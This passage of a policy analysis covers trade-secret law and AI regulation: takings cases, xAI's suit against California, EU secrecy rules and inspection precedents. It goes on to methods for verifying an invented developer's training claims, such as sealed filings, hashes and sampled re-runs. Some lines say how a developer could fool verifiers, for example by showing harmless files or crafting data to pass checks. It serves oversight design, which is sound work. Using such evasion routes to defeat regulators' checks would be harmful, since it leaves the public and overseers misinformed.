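The Takings Clause of the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the clause covers trade secrets. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test data to sell its pesticides. Congress later let the agency publish some of this data and use it when considering competitors' products. Whether the government owed Monsanto compensation depended on the law in force when the company submitted the data.

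| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said about secrecy | Could Monsanto claim compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No explicit promise | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The agency would protect data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | The agency could use and publish some data under stated conditions | No |

The Court did not strike down the law. Monsanto had to go through arbitration before it could seek any compensation still owed for data from the middle period.

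From 1978, Monsanto knew the disclosure conditions and accepted them in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. A government could apply the same reasoning to an AI licence if it stated in advance what it might publish. Musser notes that some scholars reject this reasoning because they think the government cannot make a company give up property rights to get a licence. They can cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that selling raisins is not a special benefit the government can trade for someone's property. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances. A developer would presumably argue that its chatbot is closer to raisins than to pesticides, but pesticides are the better comparison for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

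Companies can also have a reasonable expectation of secrecy without an explicit promise. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report their products' ingredients and let the state publish them if this could reduce public health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit struck down the law. As Hattingh explains, the court found that Philip Morris could expect secrecy because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

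The ruling is a poor guide to later cases because the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a trade secret is automatically a taking because it destroys the whole property. The other applied the usual test, which weighs the economic loss, the company's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. According to Musser, no other court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. Massachusetts had provided no way to compensate the companies.

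A drug-pricing case had the opposite outcome. Oregon makes drug companies explain large price increases to a state agency. The agency publishes the reports but must leave out trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the industry's challenge and found that none of the three factors supported it.

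The industry association PhRMA (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. One question it raises is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever have a reasonable expectation of secrecy (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, 2026). In June the Court asked the federal government for its opinion (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026).

If heavy regulation weakens the expectation of secrecy, AI developers may have a stronger claim than drug companies for methods they invented when few AI laws existed. Their claim should be weaker for methods they invent after legislators set the conditions for disclosure. Hattingh therefore wants legislators to write public-interest exceptions into AI laws now, before companies can argue that they relied on there being none.

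### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued three days before the law took effect in January 2026. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them are trade secrets, and that publication would destroy that status. It also objects that the law gives companies no way to mark information as confidential.

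In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge accepted that details about datasets could be trade secrets, but criticised xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading", according to Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) adds that xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries, which makes it harder to argue that any summary must reveal a secret.

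xAI also argued that the law violates its right to free speech by forcing it to speak. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that this would succeed, but xAI needed to show that success was likely. The company appealed, and on 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* A broad ruling on free speech could endanger other AI transparency laws, including California's SB 53, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. A ruling on trade secrets alone would probably do less damage.

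A confidential filing is much easier to defend against both arguments. If Northlight describes its gating rule to a regulator that keeps it confidential, rivals still can't use the rule and it remains Northlight's trade secret. Northlight might have a claim if the regulator later published the rule or used it to help a competitor.

The Ninth Circuit applies its strictest free-speech test to government reporting requirements only if they demand a political or ideological statement, according to Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you*. A parameter count is not such a statement. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, notes that the same court has applied free-speech limits even to reports that only the government would read. That case concerned a California law that required companies to give opinions on how their services might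 expose children to harm. Requiring a developer to report how many experts a model has should be legally safer than requiring its opinion on how dangerous the model is.

### Keeping an American filing secret

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but agencies may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators* explains that companies no longer have to prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required, so a law on AI declarations should provide one.

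The exemption allows officials to withhold a secret but does not require them to. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a trade secret without authorisation, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. But it does not apply to disclosures "authorized by law", and Baker Botts warns that a new AI transparency law could provide that authorisation. If Congress told a regulator to publish whatever the public needs to understand catastrophic risks, an official who decided that Northlight's reinforcement learning recipe met that description could publish it without committing a crime.

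Congress lets the EPA disclose pesticide formulas in some circumstances but bars the Food and Drug Administration from revealing how companies make their drugs. An AI law would need to be equally clear about what the regulator may disclose. The Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that the Trade Secrets Act is not by itself a promise of confidentiality that a company can rely on in a takings claim. The Act also mainly covers federal employees, so legislators would need separate secrecy rules for the private auditors that some American proposals include.

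Musser suggests that legislators who may later want to publish information should avoid promising to keep it secret, because the promise would strengthen a claim for compensation. But without a promise, developers would have less protection against public requests for the information and more reason to write vague answers. A law could guarantee secrecy for the gating rule and the recipe, but warn developers that the regulator might publish a yes-or-no answer about whether any reward depended on the model's hidden reasoning.

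### The European rules

Article 78 of the AI Act imposes a duty of secrecy on the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, which would include outside experts. The EU's founding treaties also forbid officials to reveal business secrets, even after they leave their jobs, and let companies seek damages for harm the EU's institutions cause. Members of the public can request EU documents, but the institutions can refuse if releasing them would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies their release.

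The Trade Secrets Directive (2016) defines a trade secret much as American law does and lets the owner sue anyone who unlawfully acquires, uses or discloses one. It does not override laws that require companies to give information to the authorities. Northlight therefore could not cite the directive to refuse a valid request from the Commission, but it could argue that the request went beyond what was "strictly necessary" under Article 78.

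Gauci objects that the AI Act does not define that phrase or provide a procedure for settling such disputes. He would give companies 30 days to justify a claim of confidentiality. If they failed, the authority would get the material in a secure setting. A deadline makes sense because a dispute over one document could otherwise last until after the developer had released the model and started training the next.

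Gauci finds support in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a credit-scoring company that had refused to explain an automated decision. The EU's highest court held that the company could not use trade secrecy as a blanket excuse, and that an authority or court had to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the other person's right to an explanation. The ruling makes a flat refusal harder to defend, but it does not settle what an AI developer must show a regulator, because the case was about an individual's rights under data protection law.

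### Source code in trade agreements

Some trade agreements limit what a government can demand from foreign developers. Under Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), a government may not demand access to source code owned by a company from another member country, or to any algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software.

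Under the agreement, an algorithm is a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. If Northlight were Canadian, its full gating rule would fit that definition, but its parameter count would not. The weights are harder to classify because nobody wrote them as code.

Under an exception, regulators may require a company to make source code or an algorithm available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, if they guard against unauthorised disclosure. An American official could therefore ask a Canadian developer for its gating rule after a surprising test result. A law that made every developer file its training code before release would be harder to defend, unless each review counted as a specific examination. The government could also invoke the agreement's broad exception for measures it considers necessary for its essential security.

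Other trade agreements offer different protections. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific agreement, protects the source code of mass-market software but does not mention algorithms. The EU's agreement with the United Kingdom protects source code generally, but its exception for regulators covers only the public safety of users online. That exception might not cover a Commission inspection of a British company's unreleased model, so the Commission might have to use one of the agreement's general or security exceptions.

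None of these clauses protects a company from its own government. American developers also can't use the USMCA against the Commission, because the EU is not a party to it.

### The dispute over redactions

Laws that require developers to publish safety documents usually let them redact trade secrets. Hattingh examined bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois in 2025 and found that none had a procedure for challenging these redactions. A company could legally hide a testing method that the public needed to understand if the method really was a trade secret. It could also make a doubtful trade secret claim, knowing that nobody would check it.

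Oregon's experience with drug prices suggests that companies will use such an exemption heavily. By May 2020, drug companies had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, according to the Ninth Circuit, and the state had never published any information that a company claimed as a trade secret. Some or even most of the claims may have been valid, but checking that many would take a regulator a lot of work.

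Hattingh proposes that companies should not be able to redact trade secrets that the public needs to know to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. A state's attorney general would review redactions and could contest them, after giving the company a chance to suggest another way to disclose the same facts. Model weights could stay exempt.

The industry thinks regulators already ask for too much. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told Roll Call in June 2026 that the audits and data sharing in a draft federal bill could put trade secrets at risk. Perault argues that disclosure rules hurt start-ups most, because start-ups have few lawyers and can face penalties for mistakes. He would instead require a short public fact sheet with details such as the model's release date, supported languages and results on standard tests. The sheet would not cover architecture or training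 methods.

Perault's concern about start-ups is reasonable for a law like AB 2013, which applies to small developers as well as large ones. It is much weaker for laws that apply only to companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. His fact sheet would help customers choose a model, but a regulator would learn almost nothing from it about catastrophic risk.

The risk of leaks makes NetChoice's objection harder to dismiss. But if nobody outside the company can see the unredacted document, nobody can tell whether the company is hiding a valuable method or an embarrassing test result. Hattingh accepts that disclosure to regulators alone could meet some of the public's interest in the information.

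### After a secret reaches a foreign state

A company can ask an American court to stop a rival from using a stolen trade secret and to award damages. Winning can be difficult even against another American company. xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI employees to obtain secrets, but in June 2026 a judge dismissed the case for the second time. The judge held that asking new employees about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

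Foreign governments are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts, so Northlight probably could not sue a foreign intelligence service that copied its gating rule from a regulator. Prosecutors could charge the individual spies, but could arrest them only if they travelled to a country willing to extradite them. The gating rule would still legally be Northlight's trade secret, provided the foreign state kept it from everyone else.

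Trade measures have gaps too. The US International Trade Commission can block imports of goods made with stolen trade secrets, but an appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that this power does not cover data sent electronically. The commission therefore could not block a model that customers download or use online. The United States can also sanction foreigners who steal trade secrets, which would hurt a company that needs American customers or banks but would matter much less to a military laboratory.

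The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect trade secrets, but its specific rule on test data that companies must file with governments covers only medicines and agricultural chemicals. International organisations are usually immune from national courts, so an AI treaty would need its own rules on leaks, including who would compensate the developer.

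## How have inspectors in other industries handled secrets?

Under existing treaties, foreign inspectors have visited private companies' chemical plants and uranium enrichment plants for decades, and the owners have kept most of their technology secret. This works mainly because the inspectors are looking for a substance, which an instrument can identify without showing how the plant made it. A rule about training methods in an AI treaty would give inspectors no substance to look for. The closest precedent for such a rule is an American regulator's plan to inspect trading firms' source code, which it abandoned in 2020.

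### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers many chemicals with ordinary uses, such as an ingredient of mustard gas that also goes into ballpoint pen ink. Governments therefore declare the plants that make or use such chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects some of them. An inspector could learn how a company runs its process, what else it makes and who its customers are.

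American opponents of the treaty feared that foreign competitors would use inspections to steal these secrets. Opening remarks at an April 1997 hearing warned of industrial espionage (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*). The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) claimed that as many as 8,000 American companies might face new reporting duties, and that trial inspections suggested they would lose confidential information. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, was less alarmed in its 1993 paper on the treaty. It thought verification would unavoidably put some trade secrets at risk, but that companies could reduce the risk by preparing.

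The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits the organisation to requiring the minimum information it needs, and lets the country that supplies information designate it as confidential. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. A country gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to confidential information about activities on its territory.

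The confidentiality policy in OPCW (2017) has three levels. The last column of the table shows how Northlight, the invented developer, might use a similar system.

| Level | Harm from a leak | Chemical example | Northlight's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm | Routine confidential letters | Training compute |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished information about a production process | Numbers of layers and experts |
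| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Process diagrams, exact settings, customer lists | The gating rule and the reinforcement learning recipe |

Other governments can see a declaration even at the highest confidentiality level. Members routinely receive one another's declarations so that each can check that the others are complying. A company's most sensitive process data usually gets better protection, because it can stay at the plant and inspectors can read it there.

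Outsiders can also work out a secret that the organisation itself has kept. OPCW (2025) lists eight countries that declared chemical weapons but calls one only "a State Party", because that country wants its name kept highly protected. Outside analysts identified it as South Korea long ago.

### What a site may hide

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of almost any site. The inspected country then negotiates what the inspectors will see, under an arrangement called managed access. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows the inspected country to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or have the inspectors choose a random sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything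 it hid has nothing to do with the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

No government had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024, so the evidence about such inspections comes from exercises. Tucker (2002) reports in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that British officials ran trials at government sites and concluded that no building was too sensitive to allow some form of access. The officials also found that inspectors grew suspicious when a host seemed too helpful.

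Companies use similar techniques in routine inspections. Brock (2000), in *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, told Congress how the first seven American companies had handled their inspections. One moved barrels of unrelated chemicals into a room the inspectors would not enter. Another covered the parts of its pipes that identified what was inside, and a third made sure its control-room screens showed nothing sensitive. Some companies wrote summary sheets because their raw production data would have revealed too much. Government staff escorted the inspectors at all times, and an FBI official was on site to guard against spying.

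The companies believed they had protected their secrets while still satisfying the inspectors. But a company might not notice that an inspector had memorised something, and Brock testified only four months after the first inspection in the United States. The companies put the cost of an inspection at between $6,000 and $107,000.

The later record is also fairly reassuring. The OPCW has a 20-member commission to settle confidentiality disputes, and OPCW (2016) reported that nobody had used it since its creation in 1997. Melono's (2024) *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* described its members still practising on mock disputes. The lack of cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because the commission only hears disputes between governments, or between a government and the OPCW, so a company would need its government to take up a complaint.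 The treaty also exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff. The known Russian attempt to hack the OPCW in 2018 targeted its wireless network, which inspection rules would not have protected.

Even simple declarations are often inaccurate. OPCW members must declare shipments above a set size when they trade listed chemicals with each other. They declared 807 such shipments for 2023, and the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of them, or about 70%. An AI treaty body that compared chip sellers' records with buyers' should expect many honest mistakes too.

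### Where the chemical rules fit AI badly

If Northlight had to prove only how much compute it had used for its medical model, it could hide the new gating rule, much as a chemical company covers a pipe. But if a treaty allowed only approved methods, inspectors would be there to check the gating rule itself. Managed access lets a site hide information unrelated to chemical weapons, so a treaty with equivalent wording would give Northlight no right to hide the rule.

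Chemical inspectors can also recognise what they find much more easily than AI inspectors could. An inspected country can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so the results need not reveal a company's other ingredients. The OPCW's reference library for mass spectrometry, a common technique, covered 4,711 chemicals at the end of 2024, only 64 more than four years earlier. A library of training methods would need far more frequent additions, and a small change to the code could make a known method hard to recognise.

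Lists have failed in chemistry too. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to its lists only in 2019, the year after an attack with one of them in England. Chemists can at least test whether an unfamiliar molecule is toxic, whereas an AI inspector would have to train models to learn whether an unfamiliar gating rule matters.

### Centrifuge halls

Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of it, most power-station fuel contains 3% to 5%, and nuclear weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. Many plants enrich uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders connected in long chains called cascades. The same plant could make fuel or bomb material, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects it.

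A centrifuge design is a commercial secret that is also dangerous to leak. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to make material for nuclear weapons. An IAEA inspector who learned too much could therefore help spread the technology the inspections were meant to control. AI inspectors would pose the same problem if a method stolen through an inspection helped another country train a forbidden model.

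The IAEA's standard agreement from the early 1970s requires countries to supply design information about their nuclear plants, such as the layout, the capacity and the route the uranium takes. The agency may ask only for the minimum it needs. If a country considers some of this information especially sensitive, inspectors can read it on that country's premises and leave it there. A country can also ask the agency to draw a boundary around a secret step and measure only what crosses it. If 1,000 kilograms of uranium go in and 1,000 kilograms come out, inspectors can tell that none is missing without seeing the step itself. A protocol between the UK and the IAEA (UK government, 2024) still requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect industrial secrets.

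Measuring at the boundary was not enough for a centrifuge plant, because the operator could bring in undeclared uranium or enrich some uranium far beyond the declared level. Inspectors wanted to enter the cascade halls, but there they might see how the centrifuges worked. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) finds that disagreements, particularly over this access, delayed a standard approach to inspections for more than a decade.

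In November 1980 the six countries with centrifuge technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Some participants suspected that the United States wanted to stop other countries from enriching uranium at all. West Germany and Japan also disagreed with the Americans about whether inspectors should look for undeclared activities. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands struggled to agree even though they were partners in an enrichment company. By late 1981, according to Walker, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal for the plant at Almelo.

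Menzel explains in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that the project settled on giving inspectors limited-frequency unannounced access to the cascade halls. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* dates the conclusion to 4 February 1983 and adds that inspectors would make checks outside the halls. The participants could agree on these practical measures without settling their argument about undeclared activities.

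Inspectors at uranium enrichment plants could ask to enter a centrifuge hall without warning, and the operator had to let them in within two hours. That was long enough to cover sensitive equipment but too short to rearrange a cascade of centrifuges that was making bomb material. Escorts took the inspectors along an agreed route. Without seeing inside a centrifuge, the inspectors looked for changes to the pipes and could measure how enriched the uranium inside was by holding a gamma-ray detector against a pipe.

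The visits did not have to be frequent. If inspectors made twelve visits a year at random times, the chance that at least one fell within a violation lasting a month would be:

$$1 - \left(\frac{11}{12}\right)^{12} \approx 0.65$$

A government planning to cheat would face a 65% chance of a visit, and a higher chance if the violation lasted longer.

Two hours' notice would be far too long for a data centre, because Northlight could stop a forbidden training run, encrypt the files and start a permitted one within minutes. Inspectors would need continuous records from the chips, or other evidence that the developer could not quickly change.

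Slow negotiations would also be a problem. Menzel says the study took two and a half years, and an IAEA negotiator quoted in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* was still working on the Hexapartite arrangements in 1985. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a capability to a third each year, that amount would fall to about a sixteenth during a study that long, even before negotiations ended. The negotiators might finish with a compute limit that was already too high.

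### The dispute over inspections in Iraq

Restrictions on what inspectors may see or copy protect secrets less well if some inspectors secretly work for a government. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. Governments lent it most of its staff. Iraq hid evidence, so UNSCOM also accepted help from national intelligence services, including equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi units that moved the evidence.

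In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence against Saddam Hussein's government. American officials said they had only been helping UNSCOM, the inspection commission, find hidden weapons. In March the Washington Post reported that American agents had posed as technicians working on UNSCOM's remote cameras and, without telling the commission, hidden equipment in the camera system to intercept Iraqi military communications. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for any country. Both accounts could be true, because UNSCOM might not have known what the technicians were doing.

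The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UN inspectors did not return for nearly four years. Iraq had obstructed inspections long before the newspaper reports, but the reports gave it a much better argument for keeping inspectors out. The UN replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them any in return.

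The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly bars citizens of the accusing and accused countries from the team for a challenge inspection, although the accuser can ask to send an observer. Countries can also reject individual inspectors, and by 2000 the United States had used this right to keep Cuban and Iranian inspectors out of American plants.

The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues does almost the opposite. It would send American and Chinese inspectors, share everything with both governments, and support their separate efforts to check compliance. One reason for this is that neither government is likely to stake its security on an international official's word. But the arrangement would make spying much easier. An inspector with ongoing physical access to Northlight's chips might be able to install a hidden device, as the American technicians reportedly did in Iraq.

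Iraq had to accept inspections after losing a war, whereas the United States and China could both leave an AI treaty. The threat of losing the treaty might deter them from spying, but they would also have more to gain from it, because a stolen training method could be worth a great deal to their own companies.

### Trading firms' source code

In August 2012 faulty software cost Knight Capital, an American trading firm, more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. Regulators worried that a similar failure could disrupt a whole market. In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, proposed rules called Regulation AT. Trading firms would have to test their programs, limit the orders they could send, and keep their source code and a history of important changes to it.

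The dispute was mostly about who could read the code. The proposal treated the code like an ordinary business record, which officials from the CFTC or the Justice Department could inspect on request. Otherwise, they would have needed the firm's consent or a subpoena, which a company can contest in court.

A trading firm's code contains its strategy. Suppose a program buys wheat futures whenever the price falls 2% below the weekly average. Someone who knew this could buy just before the price reached that point and then sell to the program. A competitor could also copy the strategy until it stopped making money.

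Trading firms objected that the CFTC could not keep the code safe. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner, pointed to the agency's imperfect record. It had suspended a research programme a few years earlier after an exchange operator complained that visiting economists had published work based on confidential trading data. Giancarlo also argued that firms would lose due process, because a subpoena let them object before handing over their property.

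The CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016. Officials would have needed a subpoena or a "special call", a demand that the commissioners had to approve, to see a firm's code. A minimum trading volume would have cut the estimated number of firms covered from about 420 to about 120. Giancarlo voted against the revision. Requiring the commissioners' approval would have stopped junior staff from browsing code, but a special call still would not have given a firm the protections of a subpoena.

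Giancarlo became chairman in 2017, and the CFTC never adopted the rule. The SEC disclosed the same year that its filing system had been hacked, which must have strengthened the objections about theft. In June 2020, under a new chairman, the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT. Later that year it adopted broad principles that made exchanges responsible for preventing and limiting disruptions caused by electronic trading but did not require firms to make their source code available.

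Since 2018, European Union regulators have been able to require trading firms to describe the nature of their strategies and detail their trading limits and risk controls. This approach is closer to the AI Act's documentation form than to Regulation AT, and it shows that a regulator can ask about secret algorithms without routinely collecting the code.

The trading case is the best precedent for the politics of declaring AI methods, because the regulator wanted access to the secret itself. It is a weaker guide to whether a regulator needs that access, because exchanges record every order and officials can reconstruct much of what a trading program did without reading it. An exchange can also block an order that is too large, whatever strategy produced it, but no equivalent body can intervene when someone uses a stolen AI model.

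### What an AI inspector could measure

An AI rule's resemblance to these cases depends on what it restricts.

| What the rule restricts | What inspectors would need to examine | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips, and how their owners used them | Measuring uranium entering and leaving a plant |
| Dangerous capabilities | The model's behaviour in tests | Analysing a chemical sample, though that is far more reliable |
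| Training methods | The code, or a summary they have reason to trust | Reading a trading firm's source code |

Compute is the easiest of the three to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure nobody removed them, without seeing any code. Finding out whether the chips were carrying out a forbidden training run would be harder, and might require temporary access to the code or repeating part of the work in a data centre that both sides trusted. Uranium accounting rarely runs into this difficulty, because inspectors can weigh uranium without knowing what its owner plans to do with it.

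Better methods weaken the comparison further, because a more efficient training method could make a model far more capable without changing anything in the inspectors' compute records. A more efficient centrifuge can enrich uranium faster, but a gamma-ray detector can still distinguish 90% enriched uranium from power-station fuel.

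## Can methods be checked without being handed over?

A verifying body can check some claims about a method without keeping a copy of it, and the simplest of these checks are possible now. However, nobody has built an instrument that can check training methods the way a gamma-ray detector checks uranium.

| Approach | What the verifying body learns | What stays hidden | Readiness in December 2026 |
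|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges and yes-or-no answers | A rough size or a single fact | Exact figures, and the method itself | In use |
| Reading at the developer's office | Whatever its staff read | Anything they don't open | Usable now |
| Sealed filing | Nothing until someone opens it | Everything until then | Usable now |
| Hash of a file | That the developer had the file by a certain date | The contents | Usable now |
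| Re-running samples of training | Whether the samples match the developer's record | Code and data, if the checking computers are secure | Tested on small models |
| Confidential computing | Which program ran, and its agreed output | Data and settings | On sale, but doubtful against states |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a particular statement is true | Everything else, in the best designs | Too slow for large training runs |

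### Ranges and supervised reading

A regulator that needs only a rough figure can set bands in advance and have the developer choose one. On the EU's form, for example, national authorities see only that the model made by Northlight, the invented developer, has more than a trillion parameters. Bands conceal less if the developer reports often. If Northlight moved up a band after a small change to its model, a reader would know that the true figure was close to the boundary.

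A gating rule cannot be reported as a range, so the nearest equivalent is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model uses an unpublished gating method. The answer would help rivals very little, but the regulator could not check it without more evidence.

An official could get that evidence by reading the code at Northlight's office. Northlight would open the files on a computer with no network connection, an employee would stay in the room, and the official would leave with a short finding that both sides had read. The regulator would then have no copy that could be stolen. But the official could still remember an idea as short as the gating rule.

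The official would also have to trust that the files on the screen were the ones Northlight had used, since a dishonest developer could keep a harmless version to show officials.

### Sealed filings

Northlight could instead write a full description of its methods, encrypt it, and deposit it with the regulator. Nobody would read it unless an agreed event occurred, such as a serious accident or a test score far above Northlight's forecast. Software customers have long used a similar arrangement, called escrow, to get a supplier's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt.

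The regulator should not hold the whole key, because a thief could then steal the key and the file together. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. Northlight picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line:

$$y = 7 + 3x$$

Northlight keeps the point at *x* = 1, where *y* is 10. The regulator gets the point at *x* = 2, where *y* is 13, and a court gets the one at *x* = 3, where *y* is 16. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point gives no clue. The regulator and the court could therefore open the file together without Northlight's consent, but neither could open it alone.

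The sealed file might be vague, false or blank, and nobody would find out until they needed it. An official could read the description before Northlight sealed it, but that would give up some of the secrecy. The regulator could also open a few filings at random each year, so a developer that filed nonsense would risk being caught.

The parties also have to agree on the trigger in advance. A score on a named test would be much harder to dispute than "a serious accident", which would lead to an argument just when the parties needed to act quickly.

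### Filing a hash

A developer can prove later what it wrote today without giving anyone the text. It runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string.

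Northlight would file the hash now and keep the text. If a dispute arose, it would hand over the text, and the regulator would hash it and check that the result matches the filed hash. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because Northlight could not change the text later without changing the hash.

A hash hides a long document well but a short answer badly, because anyone can hash the possible answers and look for a match. Suppose Northlight filed the hash of its parameter count alone. Someone who guessed that the count was below 10 trillion would have 10¹³ numbers to try. A good graphics card can compute ten billion hashes a second, so the search would take about 17 minutes. If Northlight had rounded the count to the nearest billion, there would be only 10,000 possibilities, and the search would be practically instant.

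The remedy is to attach a long random value, *r*, to the message, *m*, before hashing:

$$h = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

The vertical bars mean that one follows the other. If *r* is 256 bits long, a guesser has to try about 10⁷⁷ random values for each possible parameter count, which is too many to be feasible. Northlight keeps *r* secret until it reveals the count, and then reveals both.

Hashes also let a developer prove that one item belongs to a large collection while keeping the other items secret. The developer hashes each item, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To show that one document belonged to a set of a billion, Northlight would reveal only that document and about 30 hashes, one for each level of the tree.

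The regulator should accept only one filing per training run, because a developer that filed ten contradictory descriptions could later reveal whichever suited it. A hash also cannot show that the description is true. Someone has to establish that by connecting the description to the computation that took place.

### Re-running samples of training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check a developer's record of a training run against the chips that ran it. Built-in software on each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory and record its hash. The developer would keep a record of the run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would visit a random selection of chips, collect the hashes, and ask the developer for the record of the run that produced them.

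Repeating all of the training would cost as much as the original run, so the verifier would repeat only parts of it. To check a developer's claim that one version of the model led to the next, the verifier starts from the earlier version, applies the recorded data and settings, and checks that the result matches the later version. A false record should produce a mismatch at some point in the training, but Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

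Shavit calculated how many chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. For a developer with 100,000 H100 chips, it would take 60 to catch a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and about 24,000 to catch one the size of GPT-3's, 3.1 × 10²³. The number of inspections is inversely proportional to the size of the run, so catching runs at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 7,600 a year, and at 10²² FLOP each chip would need more than seven a year. The method therefore suits rules on the largest models much better than a treaty that allows only small ones.

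Random checks of the training record are more economical. If a developer has misreported a fraction *p* of its records, then *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability:

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With 300 checks, a verifier has a 95% chance of catching a developer that misreported 1% of its steps, however long the run was. But if Northlight misreported a single step out of a million, the same checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Sampling can therefore detect a substantial stage of undeclared training, but it will probably miss a brief one, even if that stage was important.

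The verifier's result also has to match the original exactly, or an honest developer will appear to have cheated. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order of addition matters. With three-digit rounding, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if the machine adds from left to right, because each 0.4 is rounded away. If it adds the two small numbers first, the answer is 101. Chips working in parallel may add in a different order each time.

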